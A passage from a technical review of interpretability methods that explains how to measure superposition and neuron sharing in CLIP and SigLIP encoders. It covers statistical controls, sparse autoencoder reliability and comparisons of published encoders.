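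Bereska and colleagues' experiments with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, show why ψ and neuron sharing need separate measures. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons so that it survives when some are switched off. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to 50%. They attribute this to the redundant copies, which leave less room for other features.

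They also tested whether superposition makes networks easy to fool. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that an attacker could exploit the interference between overlapping features. If so, superposition should decrease under adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small pixel changes designed to mislead it.

The result depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to up to twice its original value in tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons lost features in every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers had up to four times their original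 number. The increase in late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Some results from tasks with three classes don't fit this pattern, since moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. Still, a change in the training objective can alter superposition in opposite directions at different widths, so a difference between Base-sized encoders trained with CLIP's loss and SigLIP's might reverse in Large ones.

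### What the number depends on

F can't exceed the number of latents, so an autoencoder with four latents per neuron can't give a ψ above 4, and one with a single latent per neuron can't detect superposition. A wider autoencoder can also raise F by splitting features, as with light and dark red in the table. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, Bereska and colleagues found that F levelled off as they added latents, provided that the sparsity penalty λ was at least 0.1. F kept growing with λ = 0.01, and the autoencoder suppressed the features with λ = 10. A ψ measured at a single width and penalty is therefore hard to interpret.

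The same λ can also have different effects on different models. If one encoder's activations are twice as large as another's, the squared error is four times as large but the penalty only doubles. The penalty is then half as large relative to the error, so the autoencoder will tend to use more latents. Researchers can prevent this by scaling the activations of both encoders to the same average size. A TopK rule also removes the problem, but it makes both autoencoders use the same number of latents per image, even if one encoder represents more features at once.

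F excludes features that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. At an $R^2$ of 67%, the autoencoder leaves a third of the variance unexplained, and that third could contain many rare features or mostly noise. An autoencoder can also produce latents that play no part in the model's computation, and these increase F. Two autoencoders that start from different random weights may give different counts for the same layer.

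The method also assumes that each feature is a direction and contributes separately. Hue might instead be represented as a circle in two dimensions. An autoencoder could cover that circle with a dozen latents from red through green to violet, and F would be about 12 if they were equally active, even though the circle spans only two dimensions. F is also too high when features always occur together and the autoencoder gives each its own latent.

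Even the number of neurons is open to interpretation. For an early MLP in the language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues report about 21,000 active latents and an F of 5,600. The caption of their plot gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. The factor of 20 implies about 500 neurons, which matches the 512 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, but its hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. Dividing 5,600 by 512 gives a ψ of 10.9, and dividing it by 2,048 gives 2.7.

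### Measuring superposition in CLIP and SigLIP

Pach and colleagues have calculated the monosemanticity score for both CLIP and SigLIP, but it rates latents one at a time and does not measure how many features share a layer. Bereska and colleagues have a measure of this, but they tested it only on toy models, small classifiers and language-processing networks, and left vision transformers to future work. Their study therefore gives no value of ψ for either encoder.

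Most existing autoencoders for CLIP use the residual stream or the final embedding. They could be used to estimate the number of effective features per dimension, but they wouldn't fully show how features share neurons. To measure that sharing, researchers would have to train autoencoders on the 3,072 or 4,096 hidden activations of an MLP. The decoder weights would then show which latents contribute to each neuron, as in the example with the dog, the bus and the snow.

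A comparison between CLIP and SigLIP would also need the same probe images, the same activation scale and a range of widths and sparsity levels for both encoders. Plotting ψ against reconstruction error for each encoder would be more informative than reporting a single value. If SigLIP's curve lay above CLIP's at every level of error, the difference would be hard to attribute to a particular autoencoder setting. If the curves crossed, which encoder had the higher ψ would depend on how much of each layer's activation the autoencoder had to reconstruct.

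## Telling real differences between models from noise

If we measure neuron sharing in two image-text encoders, we will almost never get equal values. Part of the difference may come from the loss or the data, and part from accidents such as which photographs the researcher used. To tell these apart, we have to repeat the measurement, changing one factor at a time, and see how much the value changes.

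### Four sources of variation

| What varies | What to repeat | What a gap larger than this variation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe images | Draw new images or resample the existing ones | These two encoders differ on images of this kind |
| Sampled neurons or concepts | Draw other neurons, or leave out one concept at a time | The difference extends to the rest of the layer, or to similar concepts |
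| Autoencoder's seed | Train several autoencoders on the same activations | The difference doesn't depend on one autoencoder |
| Encoder's training seed | Train each encoder again from new random weights | The training recipes differ |

Images, training runs and autoencoders each add noise, and averaging over one doesn't remove the noise from the others. Testing one CLIP checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) on ten thousand more photographs gives a more precise value for that checkpoint, but doesn't show what a second run of the same recipe would have produced. Suppose a measure varies with a standard deviation of 0.03 between training runs and 0.02 between autoencoders trained on the same run. The average of ten autoencoders on one run has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.02^2/10} = 0.031$. Four runs with one autoencoder each reduce it to $\sqrt{(0.03^2+0.02^2)/4} = 0.018$.

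When a study rates only some of a model's neurons, the result can depend on which ones it rates. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares neurons that have a close match in another model with neurons that don't. GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron responds to a single visual feature, based on the 20 images that activated it most. The researchers did this for five non-overlapping sets of 100 neurons. The spread across the sets shows how much the result depends on the choice of neurons, but not how much it depends on the choice of images, because every set used the same 50,000.

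A study that measures every neuron in a layer avoids this problem, but it still tests only a sample of concepts, so its results for five shapes and six colours may not hold for dog breeds.

### How many shared neurons to expect by chance

Aravindan and colleagues' study of CLIP covered 24,576 units. Suppose we take the 1% that respond most to red, or 246 units, and the 246 that respond most to squares. If the two sets were independent random draws, the average number of units in both would be

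$$\frac{246^2}{24{,}576} \approx 2.5$$

with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Six or more shared units would turn up in about 4% of cases, and ten or more in about one case in 4,000. Ten shared units therefore look like strong evidence that red and square share neurons.

That conclusion depends on the units being independent, and they aren't. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many neurons in CLIP represent the same concept. If the units came in groups of ten that always responded alike, the average overlap would still be 2.5, but units would enter the sets ten at a time, raising the standard deviation to 4.9. An overlap of at least ten would then occur by chance about 22% of the time.

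Differences in activity between units also change the expected overlap. If only a fifth of the units respond to the images, both sets come from the same 4,915 units, and it rises from 2.5 to 12.3.

The way researchers select neurons can also reduce the overlap. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) looked for neurons in language models that respond to statements about one of five personality traits. They scored each neuron by how well it ranked statements about one trait above all other statements. The top 10% of neurons for different traits overlapped far less than random sets would. But each statement belongs to only one trait, so a neuron that ranks every extraversion statement at the top can't do the same for agreeableness. The same would happen when selecting neurons for colours using images of single objects.

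### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test deals with all three problems by using the real activations. We leave each image's activations unchanged and shuffle the labels among the images, keeping each image's labels together so that "red" and "square" occur together as often as before. Then we select the top 246 units for each feature again and count the overlap. If 12 of 999 shuffles give at least the overlap we observed, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013, because we count the real arrangement as one of the possibilities.

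Units that respond alike still respond alike after the shuffle, and inactive units stay inactive. The selection rule also affects the shuffled data the same way it affects the real data. If some images contain one object and others five, we should shuffle only among images with the same number of objects, because that number may affect the activations.

No unit responds to any feature in the shuffled data, so the test only shows whether an overlap could arise without any response to red or squares. To estimate how much overlap to expect between two unrelated features that both drive neurons, we can measure it in the other 29 pairs of a colour and a shape, then compare red and square with them.

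### Why some neurons look too selective

Aravindan and colleagues picked out the units whose affinities for the 16 features had the lowest entropy. Estimates of entropy from a limited number of observations are too low on average. With K features and N feature occurrences, the shortfall is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

A unit whose top 30 images each contain three objects gives 270 occurrences, three for each object. The shortfall is then 15/540, or 0.03 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). If the top images each contain one object, there are only 90 occurrences and the shortfall is 0.08. (The formula treats occurrences as independent. Allowing for the fact that each object has exactly one shape, one colour and one position gives 0.02 and 0.07.)

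Even a gap of 0.05 nats can determine which units a study selects. Suppose no unit prefers any feature, but half the units respond most to images with one object and half to images with three. The estimated entropy has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 nats in the first half and about 0.01 in the second. Practically all of the 1,000 units with the lowest entropy would then come from the first half. A researcher would conclude that these units are selective for particular features, when they only prefer images with one object. Calculating the affinities from the same number of objects for every unit removes most of this bias.

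Choosing the most selective units can also make noise look like selectivity. Suppose 24,576 units respond at random to images of single objects in six equally common colours. On average, five of a unit's top 30 images will show a red object, but with this many units, about three will have 14 or more red images by chance. If we report only those three, red objects appear in nearly half of their top images instead of a sixth.

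When we measure the three units on new images, their average will return to about five. Units that really respond to red will keep most of their preference. Researchers should therefore select neurons on one set of images and report their selectivity on another. Without a second set, even a real preference will look stronger than it is, because selection favours units whose measured preference was raised by error.

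### Comparing two encoders on the same images

We can use a paired bootstrap to estimate how much a difference between CLIP and SigLIP depends on the choice of probe images. We draw n images at random with replacement from the n probe images, calculate the measure for both encoders on that sample, and record the difference. We repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as an interval.

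Using the same draw of images for both encoders makes the interval narrower, because some images raise the measure in both encoders and that shared effect cancels in the difference. If each encoder's value has a standard error of 0.03 and the two values have a correlation of 0.8 across draws, the standard error of the difference is 0.019. With separate images for each encoder, it would be 0.042.

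Repeated images in a bootstrap draw can bias measures that compare images with one another, such as the monosemanticity score. If a latent is active on ten images, about a tenth of its pairs in each draw are two copies of the same image, with a similarity of 1. These pairs would raise the score, so the calculation should leave them out. The bootstrap should also draw whole scenes, so that images made from the same scene stay together.

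Sixteen features form 120 pairs. If we test each pair at the 5% level, we should expect six false positives even when there are no real effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. A permutation test then needs at least 2,399 shuffles, because fewer can't produce a p-value that low. A less strict method is to record the largest overlap among all 120 pairs in each shuffle. A pair is significant only if its observed overlap exceeds that maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles.

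*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether a change such as going from two objects to three moves an encoder's vector in a consistent direction. The encoders include CLIP and SigLIP, and the study applies a Bonferroni correction. As a baseline, it replaces matched pairs of images with random pairs and tests whether the real pairs agree more. In CLIP, most of the comparisons between different kinds of image passed. This test shows whether an effect exists in one encoder, but a claim that two encoders differ needs a test of the difference itself. An effect could be equally large in both and still pass in CLIP with a p-value of 0.04 and fail in the other with 0.06.

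The 120 pairs also share features. Each feature belongs to 15 pairs, so an error in the neurons selected for "red" affects all 15. A score like Aravindan and colleagues' adds a total for one feature to a total for the other. If the totals are independent and equally variable, the scores of two pairs with a feature in common have a correlation of 0.5, and the average over all 120 pairs is only as precise as the average of eight independent pairs. To test whether features that share more neurons also have closer embeddings, we should shuffle the 16 feature names in one of the two tables and recalculate the correlation. Shuffling the 120 pairs separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

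### Differences between autoencoders

A score for a sparse autoencoder can change even if the autoencoder stays the same. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a standard set of tests for language models five times on a single autoencoder, changing only the random choices inside the tests. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two single scores must differ by at least

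$$2.78 \times \sqrt2 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before we can call the difference reliable at the 95% level. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution for five runs. For a test of how well written descriptions predict when latents are active, the threshold was 0.016, with an average score of 0.84. For one test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

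Retraining the autoencoder adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and scored them at ten points during training. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant only once would have seen an apparent winner that depended on the seed.

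The latents also change from seed to seed, though how much depends on the setting. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of one autoencoder's latents had a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in a second autoencoder trained from another seed. In work by Gerasimov and colleagues, latents that failed to reappear tended to lie in a subspace that did reappear. For example, two autoencoders can describe the same plane using different pairs of directions. In such cases, the size of the shared subspace is a more stable basis for comparison than any single latent.

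This check works only if each seed gives the model different starting weights. Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders that seemed unusually stable because every run started from the same weights, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs independent starting weights, the stability advantage disappeared.

The agreement between two autoencoders trained on the same CLIP checkpoint with different seeds sets a ceiling on the agreement to expect between CLIP and SigLIP. Suppose 60% of the latents found in CLIP have a counterpart in SigLIP that is active on the same images. If the two CLIP autoencoders match for 94% of latents, CLIP and SigLIP probably differ. If the autoencoders match for only 62%, nearly all of the disagreement comes from the autoencoders themselves.

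### One training run per recipe

Suppose we train one encoder with the softmax loss and one with the sigmoid loss, using the same data and architecture, and find more neuron sharing in the second. With enough images we can be sure the two checkpoints differ, but we can't attribute the difference to the losses without knowing how much encoders trained with the same loss differ from seed to seed.

A permutation test starts from the assumption that the loss has no effect, which would make the labels "softmax" and "sigmoid" interchangeable between runs. With three runs of each, there are 20 ways to assign the labels to the six runs. Even if all three sigmoid runs score higher than all three softmax runs, two of the 20 assignments give a difference at least as extreme, the real one and the one with the labels swapped. The two-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10.

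| Runs per recipe | Ways to divide them | Lowest possible p-value | Gap needed in a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | not possible |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 4.3 s |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 2.3 s |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1.7 s |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 1.5 s |

The last column gives the smallest difference between the two averages that is significant at the 5% level in a t-test, where s is the standard deviation across runs of the same recipe. A t-test can reach significance with fewer runs, but it assumes that results from different seeds are normally distributed, which three runs can't confirm.

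When a model has been trained several times, the final confidence interval should include the variation between runs. *CleanScore* (2026), a study of how to detect leaked test questions in language models, trained each of four models with four seeds. For each model, it added the uncertainty in the mean of the four runs to the uncertainty from the test. At the 95% level, this seed term is 3.18 × s/2, or about 1.6 s on either side, where s is the standard deviation across the four runs. It would be 1.0 s if the true standard deviation were known, so much of the term's width comes from estimating s from four values.

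### Random directions

Shuffling and resampling show whether a result is repeatable, but to find out whether it depends on what the encoder has learned, we need controls in which some part of the learning is missing.

The oldest of these replaces a neuron with a random direction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) collected the images of handwritten digits that most activated single units in a network, and did the same for random combinations of units. The two sets looked equally coherent to the researchers. One random direction, for instance, favoured digits with a loop at the lower left.

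Bolukbasi and colleagues later measured this with sentences and the final layer of BERT, a language model, in an experiment that Shi and colleagues summarise. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a coordinate, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. With only 25 coordinates and 33 random directions, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the coordinates, but the gap between 82% and 14% is too wide to be chance. Inputs that lie far along any direction tend to resemble one another, and people find a description for them.

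In contrast, *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) cites a study in which rotating a layer's axes made its units less interpretable. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement, because BERT's final layer resembles CLIP's embedding, whose axes are largely arbitrary, more than it resembles a layer of hidden neurons. Either way, a theme in a neuron's top images is weak evidence about that neuron unless the top images for random directions in the same layer lack a theme.

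### Random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to latents. They trained ordinary autoencoders on language models, and versions in which some weights were random. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned. In another, each direction could change, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8. The table gives results for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with standard deviations over three seeds.

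| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one latent | Changing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.04 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |

The concept-finding test uses a single latent to predict properties such as a text's language or topic, where guessing would score 0.50. The last test edits latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. In a separate test of written descriptions, trained latents scored 0.90 and latents kept near their random starting values scored 0.88.

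The second row is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it first appears. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any given direction perpendicular to that start, so training can still align each latent substantially with a real feature. Frozen directions are a stricter control. With them, the editing score fell from 0.72 to 0.55, but they scored almost as well as trained directions at finding a concept. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match any concept fairly well.

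Across all their layers and models, Korznikov and colleagues found that full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for finding a concept, and 20 of 30 for changing a fact. Each version had only three seeds, which gives a test little power, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equal.

Trained autoencoders differ most clearly from random ones in reconstruction. To test how well reconstruction indicates correct latents, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, a common autoencoder design, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. TopK, a similar design, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered only 43%, and three other designs recovered 7–9%, mostly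 the most common ones.

The evidence for image encoders is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared published autoencoders for CLIP ViT-B/32 with untrained ones by looking at the images that activated their rarer latents, but they gave no scores. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, while many in layers 5 and 7 were hard to interpret.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports monosemanticity scores for two models that turn satellite data into vectors. It uses as a baseline the score of a unit that is equally active on every image, called the uniform level. The models' original coordinates scored at this level, as CLIP's seem to. Trained latents scored higher than latents with frozen random directions in all three seeds, but the frozen latents reached 83–87% of the trained latents' advantage over the uniform level. A score of 0.5 for a latent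 in CLIP therefore means little without the uniform level and the score of frozen latents for comparison.

Scores rise when CLIP supplies the image similarities, so the choice of outside encoder can also create an apparent difference between models. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), CLIP came first in every case when each model supplied the similarities for its own latents. That result will repeat with any number of images and seeds, but it is weak evidence that CLIP's latents are more coherent. A fair comparison uses the same outside encoder for both models, and preferably repeats the scoring with two or three different encoders.

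### Untrained networks and meaningless images

Another control applies the same autoencoder method to an untrained network. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Karvonen and colleagues on a model that had learned to predict chess moves. The board could be reconstructed with a score of 0.85 from the trained model's latents, compared with 0.01 from those of a network with random weights. In this case, the latents clearly depended on what the model had learned.

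However, some properties can be detected even in an untrained network. A linear probe scored 0.89 on a random chess model when predicting whether a player could still castle, because castling rights depend on how many moves have passed. The same could be true of colour in images. An encoder with random weights still passes on pixel values, so some of its neurons will respond more to red than to blue. Neuron sharing between two colours is therefore evidence about the effect of CLIP's training only if it differs from the sharing in an untrained CLIP.

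*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) removes the meaning from the images instead. The researchers fed CLIP pure noise and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then found the ordinary photographs that most activated each latent, and in many layers these photographs had related labels. CLIP had learned to group similar photographs before the autoencoders were trained, so coherent top images may mainly reflect that grouping.

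### Calibrated concept profiles

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) combines several of these checks in one method for interpreting neurons. Wilam tested it on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, using elements of Python as concepts. To measure how a neuron responds to "for" loops, the method uses one set of prompts that contain these loops and another that contain the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. It subtracts the neuron's average response to the second set from its average response to the first, then divides the difference by the usual spread of the neuron's responses to ordinary code.

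Wilam then generates both sets again with different surroundings and repeats the measurement. The 5% of neurons that respond most to the loop overlap by 0.87 between the two versions, while two random sets would overlap by 0.05. These values serve as the ceiling and the chance level for other comparisons. A "for" loop and a "for" inside a list expression use the same word in different roles, and their top neurons overlap by about 0.25, which is five times the chance level but less than a third of the ceiling.

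An untrained model provides a second baseline besides the chance level of 0.05. In a version of the model with random weights, the two sets of prompts for the same concept already gave an overlap of 0.28. Similar inputs produce similar activations even without training. Attributing the 0.25 to training would also require knowing the overlap between the two roles in the untrained model.

Wilam's checks also show that a study can easily resample too little. Both versions of the prompts use the same eight basic patterns for each concept and change only details such as variable names, so the difference between them doesn't include the effect of choosing other patterns. When Wilam used this difference to correct for noise, agreement came out above its theoretical maximum of 1 for about 150 of 188 concepts. He now resamples the patterns to calculate intervals. Changing how often different surroundings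 occur shifted the results more than twice as much as generating new prompts did.

The method could be applied to CLIP with generated images. One set would show a red object in various scenes, and a second would show the same scenes with the object in other colours. The researcher would use ordinary photographs to measure how much each neuron's activation usually varies. Estimating the noise would require new scenes as well as new backgrounds.

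### Signal, bias and noise

Even with perfect measurements, two encoders can differ for several reasons. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a model represents an input X as

$$f(X) = A\,(Z \odot M) + \eta$$

Z is a list of zeros and ones that shows which attributes X has, and it is the same for every model. M lists how strongly a given model expresses each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η is the error left over from training on limited data. The researchers call Z the signal, differences in A and M the bias, and η the noise.

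Representations from sparse autoencoders often agreed more between models than the original vectors did, which supports the idea that the models share a set of attributes. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the results to length 1 also consistently improved agreement. If half of the squared length of every image vector lies along a common direction, two unrelated images have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, which falls to about 0 after subtracting the average. A comparison of CLIP and SigLIP that skips this step may mostly detect differences between their average vectors.

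In a comparison of text-only models on common English words, the models agreed more on more frequent words, in a way that fits an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{frequency}}$. The error for a word seen 100 times would then be ten times that for a word seen 10,000 times. If the same holds for images and captions, two encoders trained with the same loss will disagree more about saddles than about dogs, because saddles are rarer. We should therefore attribute a difference in a feature to the loss only if the feature is about equally common in both training sets.

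A change of loss would count as bias in this framework, because it can alter M and A. A change of seed can alter them too, because M and A both depend on the final weights. The split into signal, bias and noise therefore can't replace repeated training runs. It also gives no information about neurons, because agreement between models is measured on similarities, which a rotation of A doesn't change.

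### A protocol for comparing two recipes

1. Choose the layer, the features, the measure and the main comparison before looking at any results.
2. Use the same images for both encoders. Select neurons on one half of the images and measure them on the other half.
3. Shuffle the labels at least 999 times, selecting the neurons again each time, and repeat the measurement on an untrained encoder with the same architecture.
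4. If the measure uses sparse autoencoders, train at least three per encoder from different starting weights, and add one with frozen random directions.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference between any two checkpoints with a paired bootstrap over images or scenes, and correct for the number of feature pairs tested.
6. Train at least four encoders with each recipe. Reduce each one to a single number by averaging over its autoencoders, and run the permutation test on those numbers.
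7. If only one checkpoint exists for each recipe, report a difference between the checkpoints and don't attribute it to the loss.

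## Comparisons of published encoders

Most comparisons of image-text encoders use models that have already been released, because training one from scratch is expensive. Usually each recipe has only one checkpoint, so nobody can measure how much the results would vary with the training seed. The recipes also differ in several ways at once. Comparing published encoders can still show which properties are common to many recipes, and how much an apparent difference between two encoders depends on the tool used to measure it.

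### How the recipes differ

| Encoder | Main loss | Training data | Image pooling | Added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Softmax | 400 million private web pairs | Class token | None |
| OpenCLIP | Softmax | Public web pairs, often from LAION | Class token | None |
| DFN | Softmax | 2 billion filtered web pairs | Class token | None |
| SigLIP | Sigmoid | WebLI, Google's private web pairs | Learned query | None |
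| SigLIP 2 | Sigmoid | WebLI, in many languages | Learned query | Captioning, self-distillation, masked prediction |
| AIMv2 | Predicting image patches and caption words in sequence | Public and private pairs | Learned query, added later | Contrastive stage to add a text encoder |

OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. DFN, from Apple, follows CLIP's method but selects its training pairs with a filtering network. *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) reports that DFN's 2 billion pairs come from a pool of 12.8 billion. AIMv2, also from Apple, differs from the others because its training uses a contrastive loss only late and in a secondary role.

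CLIP differs from SigLIP and SigLIP 2 in loss, data and pooling, and SigLIP 2 also adds other losses. If SigLIP 2 had less neuron sharing than CLIP, that comparison alone couldn't show how much of the gap came from the sigmoid loss, the multilingual captions, or self-distillation, which trains the encoder to give similar outputs for different crops of an image. Differences missing from the table, such as image size and patch count, could also contribute. The Large SigLIP 2 that Cornet and colleagues tested cuts a 384-pixel image into 576 patches, while CLIP ViT-L/14 normally cuts a 224-pixel image into 256.

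CLIP and OpenCLIP use the same loss, so comparing them provides a rough check on whether the loss explains the differences between CLIP and SigLIP. If CLIP differs from OpenCLIP as much as it does from SigLIP, something other than the loss can produce a gap of that size.

### Latents in four embedding spaces

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the final embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each encoder, they used 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with human-written captions.

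Researchers first plotted how much of the embeddings' variance several methods could reconstruct with a given number of active directions. In all four encoders, sparse autoencoders did better than an older method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the other sparse autoencoder designs. Embeddings that vary along only a few directions are easier to reconstruct, whatever features they contain, so a higher curve for one encoder would not mean that it had less superposition.

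To find out which latents recur on retraining, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with different seeds on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings. Each had c = 4,096 latents. For two autoencoders with latent directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, they paired the latents one to one so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and took the average:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

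Average stability over all latents was only 0.16, but the latents contributed very unequally to the reconstructions. Papadimitriou and colleagues define a latent's energy as its average activation over the dataset. The 512 latents with the most energy had about 99% of the total, and their stability was 0.92.

If the top 512 latents match equally well in the full comparison, they contribute 512 × 0.92/4,096 = 0.115 to the overall 0.16. That leaves an average of about 0.05 for the other 3,584. Random unit vectors in about 1,000 dimensions would reach roughly 0.1 after the same pairing, so the rarer latents show no sign of agreement.

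Some rare latents are still meaningful, including ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. The yak latent has low energy because few COCO photographs show a yak, even if it responds strongly to those that do. But if two autoencoders trained on SigLIP 2 don't learn the same yak latent, we can infer little about CLIP from its absence in an autoencoder trained on CLIP. Comparisons are more reliable for common features such as "red".

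The mix of images and captions used to train the autoencoder matters less for the common latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues tried seven mixtures, from five images per caption to five captions per image. The number of latents for each kind of input rose with that input's share of the mixture, while the latents with the most energy stayed in similar places on a two-dimensional map. This evidence is weaker than the stability scores because it is visual and such maps distort distances.

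### Latents for images and latents for text

CLIP and SigLIP place images and captions in one space, so we might expect one latent for "dog" that responds to both photographs of dogs and the word. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this with a modality score for each latent:

$$M_i = \frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images} + \text{average activation on captions}}$$

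A latent that is equally active on images and text scores 0.5, while one that responds only to images scores 1. In all four encoders, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, and latents with scores near these extremes had almost all the energy. AIMv2 showed the same pattern despite its different training, so the pattern doesn't depend on using either the softmax or the sigmoid loss.

A latent can respond only to images even if its direction does not separate images from captions. When Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction to classify embeddings as image or text, many did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They attribute the mismatch to the autoencoder's sparsity rule, which can turn a small difference between embeddings into a difference in whether a latent is active at all. For example, if a photograph of a dog scores 0.35 along the "dog" direction,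 its caption scores 0.25, and a latent needs at least 0.30 to be active, then the latent is active only for the photograph.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked for pairs of latents that connect images and text. Their bridge score for an image latent and a text latent is how strongly the two are active together on matching image-text pairs, multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions. In CLIP, a text latent for "banana" had high bridge scores with image latents for bananas on a table and bananas in someone's hand. Counting these latents as separate features would overstate the number of concepts in the embedding.

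### A different autoencoder gives a different picture

It is unclear how much of this split comes from the encoder and how much from the autoencoder. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) added a small term to the autoencoder's training to favour latents that respond to both images and text. The term rewards similarity between the latent activations for each matching image and caption. The idea is that a concept both encoders represent should be about equally active, on average, in images and in captions.

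Ordinary and aligned autoencoders were trained on a million LAION embeddings with the same settings. Both used matching pursuit, which chooses one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. The extra term in the aligned autoencoders lowered $R^2$ by at most 0.022. The two kinds therefore explain the embeddings almost equally well, but they assign the similarity between images and captions to different latents.

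In the table, "shared ratio" is the part of that similarity due to latents that respond to both images and text, divided by the part due to latents that respond to only one. "Recall lost" is how much worse the encoder gets at finding matching pairs when the latents that respond to only one are removed.

| Encoder | Shared ratio, ordinary | Shared ratio, aligned | Recall lost, ordinary | Recall lost, aligned |
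|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP Large | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

SigLIP's shared ratio is four times that of CLIP ViT-B/32 when measured with the ordinary autoencoder, but about half of CLIP's when measured with the aligned one. A study that used only one autoencoder could therefore have reported a clear difference between the encoders, with the direction depending on which autoencoder it used.

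CLIP and OpenCLIP use the same loss, but the gap between them is also larger than the gap between CLIP and SigLIP under both autoencoders, so differences of this size can arise without a change of loss. The models' training data could explain this, as could training the autoencoders on LAION, which resembles the data behind many OpenCLIP models.

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared latents carry the entire match between images and captions, and that unshared latents act mainly as a constant offset for each kind of input. This fits the results for SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and OpenCLIP Large well, where removing the unshared latents hardly affected retrieval. In CLIP ViT-B/32, however, removing them lowered recall by 0.125. They also describe the shared ratio as rising more than tenfold across the models, but it rose that much only in CLIP ViT-B/32. In the other five models, it rose by a factor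 of between 1.6 and 3.9.

An aligned autoencoder, which is rewarded for finding shared latents, might find them even where none exist. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial embeddings with known features. When the same feature had different directions in the two kinds of input, the ordinary and aligned autoencoders recovered the features equally well, with a matching accuracy of about 0.82. When the directions were identical, accuracy was 0.29 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.52 for the aligned one. The reward therefore improved recovery of shared features without reducing accuracy in the other case, though recovery was still far from perfect.

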